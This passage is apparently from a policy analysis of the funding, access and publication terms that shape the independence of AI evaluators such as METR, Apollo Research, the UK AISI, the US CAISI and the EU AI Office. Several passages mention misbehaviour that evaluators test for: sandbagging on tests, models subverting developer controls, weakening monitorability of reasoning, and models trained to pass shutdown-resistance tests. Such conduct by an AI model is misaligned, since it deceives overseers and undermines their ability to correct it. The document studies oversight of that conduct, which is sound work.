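The comparison with credit rating agencies is in some ways too pessimistic. An issuer needs a rating to sell bonds to many investors, so it has a strong reason to shop for a high one. Developers have mostly been free to release models without an outside evaluation, and those that pay for one may want to find flaws before their customers do. An evaluation can also help engineers find what to fix, whereas a rating is of little use to an issuer except as a signal to others. The conflict of interest is probably weakest for private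 tests during development and strongest for public reports that a company needs for a launch or to satisfy a regulator.

Investor-paid credit ratings are also easier to produce without the rated company's help than AI evaluations are without the developer's. Egan-Jones could work from published accounts and market prices. An evaluator can similarly buy access to a public model, but it needs permission to assess an unreleased model or a company's internal monitoring. The developer can withhold that access even if readers or donors pay the whole cost of the evaluation.

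Researchers could test the effect of fees on AI evaluation directly if a paid evaluator and a donor-funded one answered the same question about the same model. In November 2026, OpenAI brought in both Apollo, which normally charges, and METR, which does not, but it gave them different subjects. Anthropic could run the test by asking Faculty and METR to assess the same safeguards separately and letting both publish before either sees the other's report.

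## Access, computing credits and publication rights supplied by developers

METR takes no payment for assessing AI developers, but it could not do much of that work without their cooperation. METR says companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it model access and free tokens for evaluations, research and engineering. For deeper assessments, it also needs internal documents, interviews with staff and permission to publish what it learns. A developer can withdraw any of these, so even an evaluator that charges no fee could lose them by publishing a critical report.

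### What developers supply

| Supply | If a developer withdraws it | Can money replace it? |
|---|---|---|
| Public models | The evaluator looks for another way to buy access | Usually, through a cloud provider |
| Unreleased models and raw reasoning | Tests wait for release or never happen | No |
| Free tokens | The evaluator pays list price or runs fewer tests | Yes |
| Internal documents | The evaluator works from published claims | No |
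| Staff interviews | The evaluator relies on documents and former employees | No |
| Permission to publish | Findings based on confidential information stay private | Only indirectly |

Developers do not sell the most useful kinds of model access. For its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, METR received the final model, a "railfree" version and the raw chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. OpenAI says this kind of access helps assessors spot sandbagging, a model's deliberate underperformance on a test. If OpenAI had refused, METR could have bought access only to the ordinary version after release, without the raw chain of thought. Even testing just before launch can be too late. Apollo Research argues that testing finished models could not have caught the problem behind the attack on Hugging Face, because that problem arose much earlier in development.

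A developer may also have good reasons to end access. In August, METR disclosed two security incidents from earlier in the year. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. After a worse breach, a developer could reasonably suspend access, and outsiders might be unable to tell whether the motive was caution or retaliation. They might not even hear about the suspension, because METR trains its staff not to confirm that they lack access to something. Such confirmations can reveal developers' secrets by exclusion, but withholding them could also hide a retaliatory suspension.

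Of the things developers give evaluators, computing credits are the easiest to replace. According to *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were already giving METR these credits during its early informal pilots.

Internal documents let an evaluator check a developer's argument against the evidence behind it. For its 2025 review of an Anthropic risk report, METR received existing internal materials, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees, none of which it could have bought elsewhere. In a later review, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automating AI research. One problem was a survey of how staff used the models, which METR thought was too small and crude to be much evidence about the overall risk. But METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*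 noted that the report relied substantially on non-public evidence, and METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out.

Anthropic continued to work with METR after this criticism. By early November, METR had published two more reviews of Anthropic's risk reports and a pre-release evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, and Anthropic had given METR's staff much deeper access. This is good evidence that an evaluator can criticise a developer and keep working with it. But Anthropic was publicly promoting outside evaluation at the time, and dropping its best-known evaluator would have seriously harmed Anthropic. A less well-known evaluator might not have this protection.

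Interviews help evaluators learn what nobody wrote down. If a developer refuses interviews, an evaluator can turn to former employees, but their knowledge goes out of date and they may have signed confidentiality agreements. Offering current employees money for information would be improper and would probably get them fired.

Publication rights can determine whether the public learns anything from the access and credits that developers supply. In November 2025, OpenAI released excerpts from its contracts with evaluators. They required evaluators to get written approval before publishing their research, and treated the evaluator's own work product, the outputs of unreleased models and the contract terms as confidential. An evaluator bound by all these clauses could find a serious flaw and have no right to report it or explain its silence. One excerpt let confidentiality lapse after two years,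 except for trade secrets, but by then the model would be obsolete. Money helps only because an evaluator that can afford to lose a contract can hold out for better terms.

### Four sets of terms

METR's two assessments from the first half of 2026, its team at Anthropic and OpenAI's November agreements show how much these terms vary.

| | GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation | Frontier Risk Report | METR's team at Anthropic | OpenAI's four agreements |
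|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date | June 2026 | February to March 2026 | From October 2026 | Signed November 2026 |
| Access | One model, its raw reasoning and written answers | Best internal models at four companies, raw reasoning and non-public facts | Tools similar to those of Anthropic's own risk teams | Agreed subjects, models and records |
| Duration | Not stated | One month | No end date reported | Four months for Apollo, six weeks for Transluce |
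| Redaction | OpenAI could block anything based on non-public information | Companies could remove or anonymise their non-public information | Limited categories | OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence |
| Publication | Needed OpenAI's approval | Needed no company's approval | Needs no approval | Apollo may publish its own conclusions; Transluce may not publish results on internal-only models |
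| Payment | None to METR | None to METR | None to METR | None to METR; other fees not reported |

METR's donors pay its staff costs in all four cases, while the developers contribute access and their own employees' time. Anthropic pays Accenture for its separate work, but coverage of Anthropic's programme does not mention whether it also pays the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio. OpenAI's terms with its other three evaluators are also unclear, since ITPro gives no fee for any of them. In 2025 OpenAI's policy was to offer every outside assessor payment, credits or both, which they could decline. Apollo normally charges the market rate, so OpenAI is probably paying it.

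OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol. The two sides had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential information, and METR did not change its conclusions or tone because of the review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. An informal understanding offers little protection if the people who made it leave or a finding threatens an important launch.

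METR had obtained better terms a few months earlier for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could each decide what non-public information about them METR disclosed, but they had no right to approve the public report. METR sent them a draft a week before publication and made minor edits after their comments. The later GPT-5.6 Sol terms show that a company that agrees to favourable terms once may not do so again.

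The Frontier Risk Report had a different weakness, because any company could leave the project without public notice until it had approved the use of its information. If a company had left after seeing an alarming private report about itself, readers would not have known that it had taken part. METR also mentioned redactions only if it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions, and let companies remove some interesting supporting details without comment.

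METR admits that its need for good working relationships influenced these choices. Partly for this reason, it offered the silent exit, set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions, and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. An ordinary editor might well have cut such claims too, but it is unclear whether METR would have cut equally weak claims that flattered a company. A reader commented under the post that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation", which fairly describes METR's position under a voluntary system.

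### Anthropic's three levels

In October 2026 Anthropic began sorting its outside evaluators into three levels. At the lowest level, SecureBio and others carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Evaluators at the middle level receive more information and can publish without approval. METR is so far the only evaluator at the highest level, where six of its researchers have Anthropic laptops, office space and internal tools. Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with these researchers as they would with colleagues who work on alignment.

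METR can publish its assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and safety practices without prior approval. Anthropic may still redact some material, including customer data, legally privileged information and certain details of model architecture, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. METR can describe a redaction in general terms and say publicly whether it was justified.

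These terms look stricter on Anthropic than those of METR's November report on how much AI was speeding up the company's research. For that report, METR gave Anthropic the right to redact any non-public information. The 11 weeks of work must have started well before the October announcement, so the older terms may still have applied. METR's next major report on Anthropic will be a better test of the new terms. If Anthropic again removes most of the important evidence for competitive reasons, the limited categories will have made little difference.

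Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or reveal commercial secrets. Anthropic wants evaluators to see this evidence and give the public their reasoned conclusions. It also wants them to hold no shares in the company and not to depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets the financial conditions, but its team works in Anthropic's offices on Anthropic's laptops, so it does depend on the company operationally. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the permanent inspectors whom regulators place in large banks, although banks can't remove those inspectors and METR is at Anthropic by invitation.

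### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. It linked the agreements to its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that AI companies signed in September. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols for dispute resolution, conflict-of-interest disclosure, "cool off" periods and publication.

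METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. METR can set its own priorities within that run, query versions of the model saved during training, and read monitoring records. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that METR had proposed a broader survey. A second METR assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, still depends on the two organisations agreeing on its scope.

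Transluce has six weeks to examine the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests, and both sides plan about eight more weeks of work in early 2027. thezvi compares Goodfire's analysis of models during training to contract work and cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined, but the possibility of a future sale gives it an unusually strong reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI.

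### Apollo's four months inside OpenAI

Apollo's six researchers at OpenAI will assess whether the evidence supports four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers' controls, that strong tests do not elicit this behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the models' reasoning would reveal an attempt. Apollo will publish one report on training incentives and another on the other three claims.

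OpenAI will give Apollo's researchers relevant code and datasets, reinforcement learning runs with the available reasoning and rewards, and access to saved versions of models, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. An evaluator could learn far more from these than from questioning a finished model. But OpenAI may withhold information if sharing it would be technically infeasible, endanger security or expose intellectual property. The intellectual property exception is very broad because OpenAI's training methods are trade secrets. OpenAI has agreed not to hide data merely because it is unfavourable, though Apollo may have trouble checking this if it can't see the data.

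The rules on redaction are better. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not because the finding is unfavourable. Apollo can then explain how the removal affects its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them. For example, if Apollo found that a training run rewarded models for hiding errors and OpenAI redacted the examples, Apollo could still publish the finding and tell readers that they would have to take it on trust because they couldn't check the evidence.

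Apollo can publish information from conversations only if OpenAI confirms it in a formal attestation or Apollo finds independent evidence. For example, if an engineer mentions that a monitor was off for a week, Apollo could look for the gap in the monitoring records. If those records fall outside the agreed period and OpenAI declines to confirm the engineer's account, Apollo can report only that OpenAI declined an attestation and how this limits Apollo's conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and misunderstandings, but it also gives the company considerable control over whether Apollo can publish the facts that employees are most likely to reveal in person.

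Apollo can discuss these limits because OpenAI agreed to let it explain its terms publicly, which Apollo considers essential, according to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research*. This is an improvement on contracts whose terms were confidential. Apollo calls the pilot an ambitious first step but still thinks a fully independent assessment requires the same access as an employee has, including to training data and test logs. John Steidley of Palisade Research, another AI safety group, says that without such records, an outsider can't tell whether a developer trained a model specifically to do well on a test of whether it resists being shut down.

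### Whether this is employee-level access

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had pledged in September to match Anthropic's commitment to employee-level access. Critics argue that the November agreements fall well short of that. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four evaluators seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

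OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Evaluators can ask to speak to more employees, and Apollo can suggest names. This answers part of the criticism, but OpenAI still decides whether to grant these requests, and an employee with an embarrassing story may not want a manager to know about the request.

The agreements cover a limited set of subjects, which is probably a bigger problem than Slack. As thezvi points out, none of the four evaluators has the job of checking whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. An evaluator could have perfect access to one training run and learn nothing about whether managers overruled safety staff before a launch. thezvi still welcomes the work, because the evaluators are credible and the questions are important.

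Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), whose publisher is suing OpenAI, objects that OpenAI can often approve individual members of the evaluators' teams and choose which staff they meet. It also describes how little time three outside researchers had for the Hugging Face inquiry. They first received two days on site and later returned twice, for six days in total. That is at most 18 researcher-days, whereas six Apollo researchers working full-time for four months would have about 520. The researchers in the earlier inquiry had so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it, and they warned that the agents' judgment was significantly worse than human researchers'.

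One of seven principles OpenAI released in September is that it should have time to fix problems before evaluators publish them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). Some delay is sensible if publication would teach others how to exploit a flaw. A fixed deadline would keep developers from using the delay to postpone bad news until after a launch.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

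Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been its main technical contact with METR during the Hugging Face inquiry. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reports that Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it was dismissing him for the way he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He believed the real reason was his repeated warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

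Balesni gave a similar account in KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). He said OpenAI told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation that he had leaked intellectual property. He denied sharing any. Wang warned that remaining staff would now be afraid to raise concerns or work closely with outsiders.

OpenAI denies that it dismissed anyone for raising safety concerns. It said an investigation had confirmed that all three researchers mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures. The misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside organisation, according to company statements in thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. OpenAI also said it agreed with the recommendations in the researchers' open letter, in which they urged it to keep working with outside evaluators.

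Outsiders can't settle this dispute without knowing the details of the alleged misconduct. Both accounts could be partly true, since a company may enforce a real rule more strictly against employees who annoy it. The researchers' fear that OpenAI would end its work with METR has not come true. OpenAI and METR signed their new agreement less than six weeks after the researchers published their letter, although its scope is narrower than METR wanted.

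The dismissals could still make interviews less useful, because employees who can't tell the difference between helping an evaluator and leaking will share less to protect themselves. OpenAI could reduce this fear by publishing a rule on what staff may tell embedded evaluators and promising not to punish anyone who follows it. Anthropic's instruction to treat METR's team like colleagues is closer to such a rule, though it doesn't by itself protect an employee who later gets into trouble.

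### Would buying tokens make evaluators more independent?

An evaluator could refuse free tokens and pay the same prices as other customers. The table estimates the annual cost of doing so for 25 researchers who each work 230 days. The lowest and highest rates come from ITPro, which reports that OpenAI's researchers use about $600 worth of tokens a day and some use more than $7,000. The middle rate is OpenAI's median for October. The last column compares each cost with the $24 million a year that METR's recent commitments would provide if they covered three years.

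| Tokens per researcher per day | Annual cost | Share of $24 million |
|---|---|---|
| $600 | $3.5 million | 14% |
| $2,400 | $13.8 million | 58% |
| $7,000 | $40.3 million | 168% |

At the middle rate, the tokens would cost $13.8 million, the same as 23 employees at $600,000 each. Few donors would choose tokens over more staff, particularly as the money would go to the companies under evaluation. If running the models cost the developers half the list price, $6.9 million of the donations would be profit for them. For evaluators that charge developers, the only gain from buying tokens would be a visible price. If Apollo raised its fee to cover tokens bought from OpenAI, for example, OpenAI would be paying itself.

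Formal tests are much cheaper than daily use. At the earlier estimate of $18,000 to $180,000 per model, testing 20 public models a year would cost between $360,000 and $3.6 million. METR could afford this, and paying would stop a developer from quietly discouraging a test by cutting off credits. This would not work for unreleased models, which have no list price.

Tokens for daily work are worth more, but a developer's threat to withdraw them is weaker because an evaluator can use another company's model to write code or analyse data. If three developers each supplied a third of $13.8 million in tokens a year, losing one would cost the evaluator at most $4.6 million a year, and much less if the others gave more. The evaluator could weaken the threat further by accepting credits only for a fixed period that the developer can't shorten, and by publishing the credits' list-price value.

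If evaluators paid list price to test public models and accepted fixed credits for other work, they would remove most of their dependence on free tokens at a reasonable cost. They would still depend on developers for access.

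## Government institutes, contracts and grants

Governments can offer evaluators a legal right to test a developer's models, clearance to see secret intelligence, and a multi-year budget. Few evaluators get all three. Of the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union, only the EU has created a legal right to test frontier models, and only the UK has published a multi-year budget for its testing body.

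A government can employ its own evaluators, buy specified work by contract, or give grants to outside researchers. The table shows how these routes usually differ.

| | Own institute | Contract | Grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the question | Ministers and officials | Officials, in the specification | The applicant, within a theme |
| Time before work starts | Short once staff are in place | From under a month to over half a year | One application round |
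| Who may publish | The government | Depends on the contract; often only the buyer | Usually the researcher |
| If priorities or governments change | Ministers can redirect staff at once | Work usually continues until the contract ends | Current grants usually continue, but the next round may not open |

### The UK AI Security Institute

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a directorate of the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. No law sets out its role, so ministers could change its work without going to Parliament. It has no regulatory powers and gets models through agreements with developers. In its accounts for 2025/26, DSIT reports that AISI has such agreements with the major frontier developers, has tested more than 30 advanced models and employs over 100 technical staff.

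DSIT (2025) budgeted £66 million for AISI in 2025/26 and £240 million for the four years to March 2030, or £60 million a year. According to a footnote, this will maintain current operations, but annual funding falls by 9 per cent in cash terms in 2026/27. If inflation is 2 per cent a year, £60 million in 2029/30 will buy only what £56.5 million buys in 2026/27, and AI researchers' pay may well rise faster than prices.

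These figures are plans. DSIT may move money between years or take it from work that is not delivering results, and it still has to ask Parliament for its budget each year, as it did for 2026/27. Even so, CaSE's *Analysis of DSIT R&D budget allocations* (2025) welcomes the department's first multi-year budget since 2022 because it offers more long-term security. An AISI manager can offer a researcher a three-year post with some confidence. That would have been much riskier for Apollo Research in 2024, when it had nine months of money left.

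The Chancellor announced an additional £120 million for AISI in October 2026, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026). If AISI received it over the three years from April 2027, its annual budget would rise by two-thirds, to £100 million. Spread over six years, it would add only £20 million a year.

The Chancellor's package also includes £100 million for a new AI Biosecurity Lab, which OpenAI and Anthropic will support with up to £200 million in model credits. The lab will use AI to detect biological threats rather than evaluate those companies. But the developers' contribution could be twice the government's, which suggests that a publicly funded research body can still depend on in-kind support.

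### How the US mandate changed

The US body began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. Its job was to lead federal work on AI safety and trust, including tests of advanced models. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* calls the new centre "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science" in its heading.

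The new mandate gave more weight to national security and foreign AI. In March, NIST (2026) listed five focus areas for CAISI: spreading AI through the US economy, encouraging other countries to adopt US AI, tracking competition with China, supporting secure deployment, and protecting US AI from adversaries. None mentions that a US developer could lose control of its own model.

CAISI's daily work seems to have changed less than its official aims. It still tests frontier models, and in late 2025 it published a comparison of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with leading US models. Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman who wants to make CAISI permanent, said it had "many of the same functions" under both administrations, according to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*. The UK had also replaced "safety" with "security" in its institute's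 name in February 2025, and AISI kept testing frontier models.

The White House's priorities for CAISI have also shifted since the center was renamed. Early in 2026 Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Congress that CAISI should concentrate on standards. At a hearing in July, the day after OpenAI disclosed its agents' role in the attack on Hugging Face, he called testing and evaluation important work that requires resources.

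### CAISI's yearly budget

Congress funds CAISI one year at a time. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that CAISI received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years. That was about 0.5 per cent of NIST's total for the year, which a letter from members of Congress, *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), gives as $1.85 billion.

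CAISI also had a $10 million loan to spend over 2025 and 2026 from the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for federal technology projects. This brought its 2026 budget to about $15 million. The fund introduced a minimum repayment of 50 per cent for new projects in February 2024 and has given priority to full repayment since May 2025, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Appropriators Back $5M in TMF Funding, Match House Proposal*. If CAISI has to repay half, it will owe $5 million, half its annual appropriation.

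For fiscal 2027 the White House asked Congress to more than double CAISI's funding from a base of about $11 million. The House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026) puts the request at $27 million, with 34 new posts for NIST's AI work. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) puts it at $28 million. The committee adds the $16 million meant for CAISI's expansion to the base, while *NIST Budget Update* appears to add the whole $17 million increase for AI, including general budget adjustments.

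The Institute for Progress, or IFP, a Washington think tank, has published cost assumptions that show how many people these sums could support. It allows $350,000 for each employee, based on a salary of $195,200, and adds 10 per cent for other overheads. It then adds 10 per cent of that total for contracts and grants and 8 per cent for computing. This gives

staff = budget / ($350,000 × 1.10 × 1.18)

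or about one employee for every $454,000.

| Annual budget | What it represents | Approximate staff |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 2026 appropriation alone | 22 |
| $15 million | 2026 appropriation and loan | 33 |
| $27 million | White House request for 2027 | 59 |
| $84 million | IFP's estimate for all of CAISI's assigned work | 185 |

CAISI may have fallen back to the first row, because the loan was for 2025 and 2026 and fiscal 2027 began on 1 October without a finished budget. In May, the House Appropriations Committee voted 32 to 28 for a bill that would cut science agencies, including NIST, by 31 per cent. Mondaq's *A Bipartisan Bright Spot* (2026) expected the final cuts to be smaller but thought that stopgap funding might last into the next Congress. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) did not release five of its own bills until 12 November, and news of White House requests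 for the next stopgap appeared alongside Defense Daily's *$3.7 Billion Boost for NSSL Largest Recommended Increase for DAF*.

A stopgap funding bill usually holds agencies to the previous year's spending rate and keeps them from starting new programmes. Under one, CAISI would have a third less than in 2026 unless NIST found money elsewhere, even though the president had asked for an increase and both parties had shown interest in one. A careful manager would wait for the final bill to pass before offering any of the 34 new posts.

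IFP's figure of $84 million could be too low. It assumes that CAISI's tests can run for many years before they need major updates, freeing engineers for other work. But METR had to remove or change two-fifths of its tasks within a year. The computing budget also looks small. At 8 per cent, it comes to about $5.7 million, or $31,000 for each of 185 employees. The median OpenAI researcher would use that much in 13 working days. CAISI would therefore need free tokens from developers, or have to run much smaller tests.

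IFP also calculates that the US would spend $850 million a year if it devoted the same share of its government budget to AI evaluation as the UK does. That figure is a poor guide to how much the US needs to spend, because testing a model costs about the same in a large country as in a small one.

CAISI could look for money outside its own appropriation. IFP suggests that NIST could move some of its laboratory funds, that the Commerce Department could use a reserve for one-off expenses, and that other agencies could buy evaluations from CAISI. IFP also proposes that Congress create a NIST Foundation to accept support from philanthropies and industry for fellowships and partnerships, while Congress keeps paying for the core work. Without that limit, a foundation funded by AI developers could give CAISI the same conflict of interest that METR avoids by refusing their money.

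Obernolte's bill, H.R. 9363, would give CAISI a basis in law and $20 million a year. He thinks it needs closer to $100 million, but withdrew an amendment to raise the amount. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, a House rule kept the bill from exceeding a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee. A Senate bill, described in MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Revive Bill to Codify Federal AI Standards Center*, would also make it easier to hire technical experts. Either bill, if passed, would make CAISI harder to abolish, but Congress would normally still have to approve the money each year.

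### The European AI Office

The European AI Office, part of the European Commission, has the strongest legal position. The Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act* tender notice cites three articles of the EU's AI Act. Article 89 lets the Office monitor compliance, Article 92 lets it evaluate general-purpose models, and Article 93 lets the Commission ask a developer to reduce a risk or restrict a model's availability. The Commission can enforce such a request, whereas METR can only publish a complaint if a developer refuses to work with it.

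The Office needs technical experts to use these powers, and it gets much of their help through contracts. Its main tender was worth €9,080,000, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. The tender has six lots, averaging about €1.5 million each. Five cover particular risks, including loss of control, cyberattacks, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The total is fixed but the Office's duty to enforce the law is ongoing, so it will need new money when the contracts end.

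Buying this help took a long time. BABL AI's *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring* (2025) reported that the call was open by 17 July 2025 and that bids were due on 25 August. SecureBio (2026) announced on 3 February that its consortium had won the CBRN lot, at least six and a half months after the call opened. If time horizons double every four months, they would have roughly tripled in that time. Some of the tests an evaluator priced in August could be too easy by February.

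The European Commission asked contractors to hold workshops on possible harms, set risk thresholds with its AI Office, and build new evaluation tools that are "private to the Commission". Secrecy keeps the tests out of developers' training data, but outside researchers can't check them for errors, and other governments may have to pay for similar tests.

The tender also favoured organisations that knew how to bid. *Your AI safety org could get EU funding*, a forum post by the owner of an EU procurement company, urges AI safety groups to compete for such contracts and offers free help to those that lack application experience. The owner has a business interest in more bids, but inexperience is plausibly a barrier. A small evaluator has to spend weeks of staff time on an application that may fail, while a large consultancy already employs people to write applications.

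A consortium of specialist nonprofits, led by FAR.AI and including SaferAI and GovAI, won the CBRN lot. The consortium will supply the Office with threat models, benchmarks and assessments of frontier models, according to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*. SecureBio had already won an award from CAISI for biological evaluations, and it reviews Anthropic's models. Each client benefits from what SecureBio learns elsewhere, but a weakness in its methods could mislead them all.

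### What METR and Epoch AI receive

Government money appears to be a minor source of income for both METR and Epoch AI. METR names AISI among its funders and has a small European contract to help the AI Office with its approach and technical methods for assessing loss of control, but it gives no amount for either. The contract's subject matches one of the tender's lots, although METR does not name the tender. The lots average €1.5 million each. If METR received that much in a single year, and its recent commitments cover three years, the contract would equal only about 7 per cent of one year's share of those commitments.

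METR could therefore lose its government income without much harm. The European contract may create a different problem, because METR is helping a regulator develop methods for judging companies that supply METR with access and tokens. A developer that disliked those methods could offer METR worse terms when they next negotiate access.

Epoch AI lists three public-sector clients, also without amounts. It consulted for DSIT in 2024/25, produced a short analysis of successive generations of AI chips in 2025 for the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a UK agency that funds ambitious research, and advised the European AI Office in 2026. Epoch may leave jobs under $30,000 off the list, so each was probably worth at least that much. At $30,000 each, the three jobs would total $90,000, less than 2 per cent of Epoch's 2025 spending, though the true total could be far higher. Epoch prefers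 to publish its work but accepts that some advice to governments on sensitive topics must stay private.

UK procurement notices give a better idea of what AISI pays for outside help. AISI runs the secretariat of the International AI Safety Report, a review of the science by experts from many countries. In *International Resource* (2025), published on 23 April 2025, DSIT explained that AISI needed an outside organisation to find, employ and pay the report's writers. On 19 May, DSIT published the award of a £720,000 contract. The process took only 26 days because the first notice was for a direct award, which lets a department choose a supplier without a competition. The drawback of direct awards is that the government has no rival bids to compare the price with.

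AISI has also paid outsiders to examine its work. DSIT's *Commissioned Review of AISI's Risk Assessment Methodologies* records offers of about £64,000 for this review, roughly 0.1% of AISI's annual budget. Few evaluators commission outside critiques of their methods, though more could afford to at this price.

AISI's grants go to researchers who propose their own projects. Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* describes a £5 million programme with awards of up to £200,000, enough for at least 25 projects on subjects such as AI misuse and the protection of critical systems. The largest award would pay one researcher METR's top advertised salary for about half a year. Grants of this size suit a university team testing a new method better than an evaluator that has to keep senior staff.

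### Political control

A government can weaken an evaluator without cutting its budget, as happened at CAISI in 2026. In April the White House removed CAISI's new head, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days in the job. In May the Commerce Department took details of CAISI's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI off its website, and in June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models. Transformer, which reported these events, gets most of its funding from Coefficient Giving, as Epoch does.

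CAISI continued to test models, and its staff appear to have tested Anthropic's Mythos and Fable shortly before the government imposed export controls on them. According to Transformer, the decision resulted from a struggle among senior officials and business leaders, and CAISI's findings seem to have had little effect on it.

Politicians can also influence an evaluator through its budget. About $5 million, nearly a third of the proposed increase for CAISI, is for evaluating frontier models and promoting AI that "protects free speech and American values", in words quoted by the House Science Committee. A future administration could replace those values with its own. The standard developers have to meet would then change with elections, and the public would learn little from the results about how dangerous a model is.

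AISI has had more influence than CAISI, partly because its people are close to the government. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister, and a former chief AI officer of the intelligence agency GCHQ became its interim director in 2025. Developers' published safety documents for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none from CAISI. Size explains part of the difference. AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff, according to Transformer. But AISI has no more legal protection than CAISI had, and a prime minister who disliked its findings could treat it much as CAISI was treated.

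### Employing evaluators or buying their work

Governments have good reason to do some testing themselves, because it can require secret information. To judge whether a model could help build a biological weapon, for example, evaluators may need facts that no government would publish. AISI works with the National Cyber Security Centre, and IFP wants CAISI to use classified intelligence on foreign AI. However, the evaluators need not be civil servants, because governments can also give contractors security clearance, as the United States does at some of its federally funded research centers.

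A private evaluator can't order a company to restrict a model, so officials have to make that decision, but they don't have to run every test that informs it. The European AI Office, for example, plans to combine its own legal powers with contractors' work.

Permanent staff can also remember what earlier models did and keep their tests running between releases, while a contractor's team may move to another client when the contract ends. The strongest objection to in-house evaluation is that this continuity depends on political support. CAISI kept its testers in 2026, but the public stopped seeing their assessments.

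Outside organisations can pay more than the government. METR's top advertised salary is 2.6 times the federal salary in IFP's model, although NIST can pay some senior scientists more than the usual limit. Kratsios wants experts to come to CAISI for "tours of duty", which would make lower pay easier to accept, but people would leave just as they learned the job. Contracting out the work avoids the pay limit, but the taxpayer then covers the higher salary through the contractor's price, and the expertise stays with the contractor.

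The European tender shows that hiring contractors can be slow, although they are often said to be faster than building in-house. Scale AI, which signed a testing agreement with the US institute before the institute was renamed, argued that in-house infrastructure would be costly, slow to build and unlikely to meet demand, but Scale sells AI services and stood to gain from this argument. A contractor's ownership can also change. In June 2025 Meta, a frontier developer, bought 49 per cent of Scale, and a government that relied on the company for testing would then have had to ask whether it was still independent.

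The most serious objection to buying evaluations is that a government without its own experts can't tell good work from bad. It may accept a weak test because the report looks professional, or ask for the wrong test. AISI was able to commission a useful review of its methods because its staff could understand the criticism. A government therefore needs a permanent core of evaluators even if it buys most of its testing.

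Contracts can also protect findings from political pressure, but only if the contractor has the right to publish. If CAISI had commissioned its assessments from outsiders with that right, the administration could still have refused to order more in June 2026, but it would have had much more trouble suppressing the finished ones. Biological weapons tests would need an exception for dangerous details. For most other evaluations, a government could agree, before seeing the results, to let the contractor publish them after a fixed period for security review, giving up its power to hide inconvenient ones.

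## Industry levies and pooled funds

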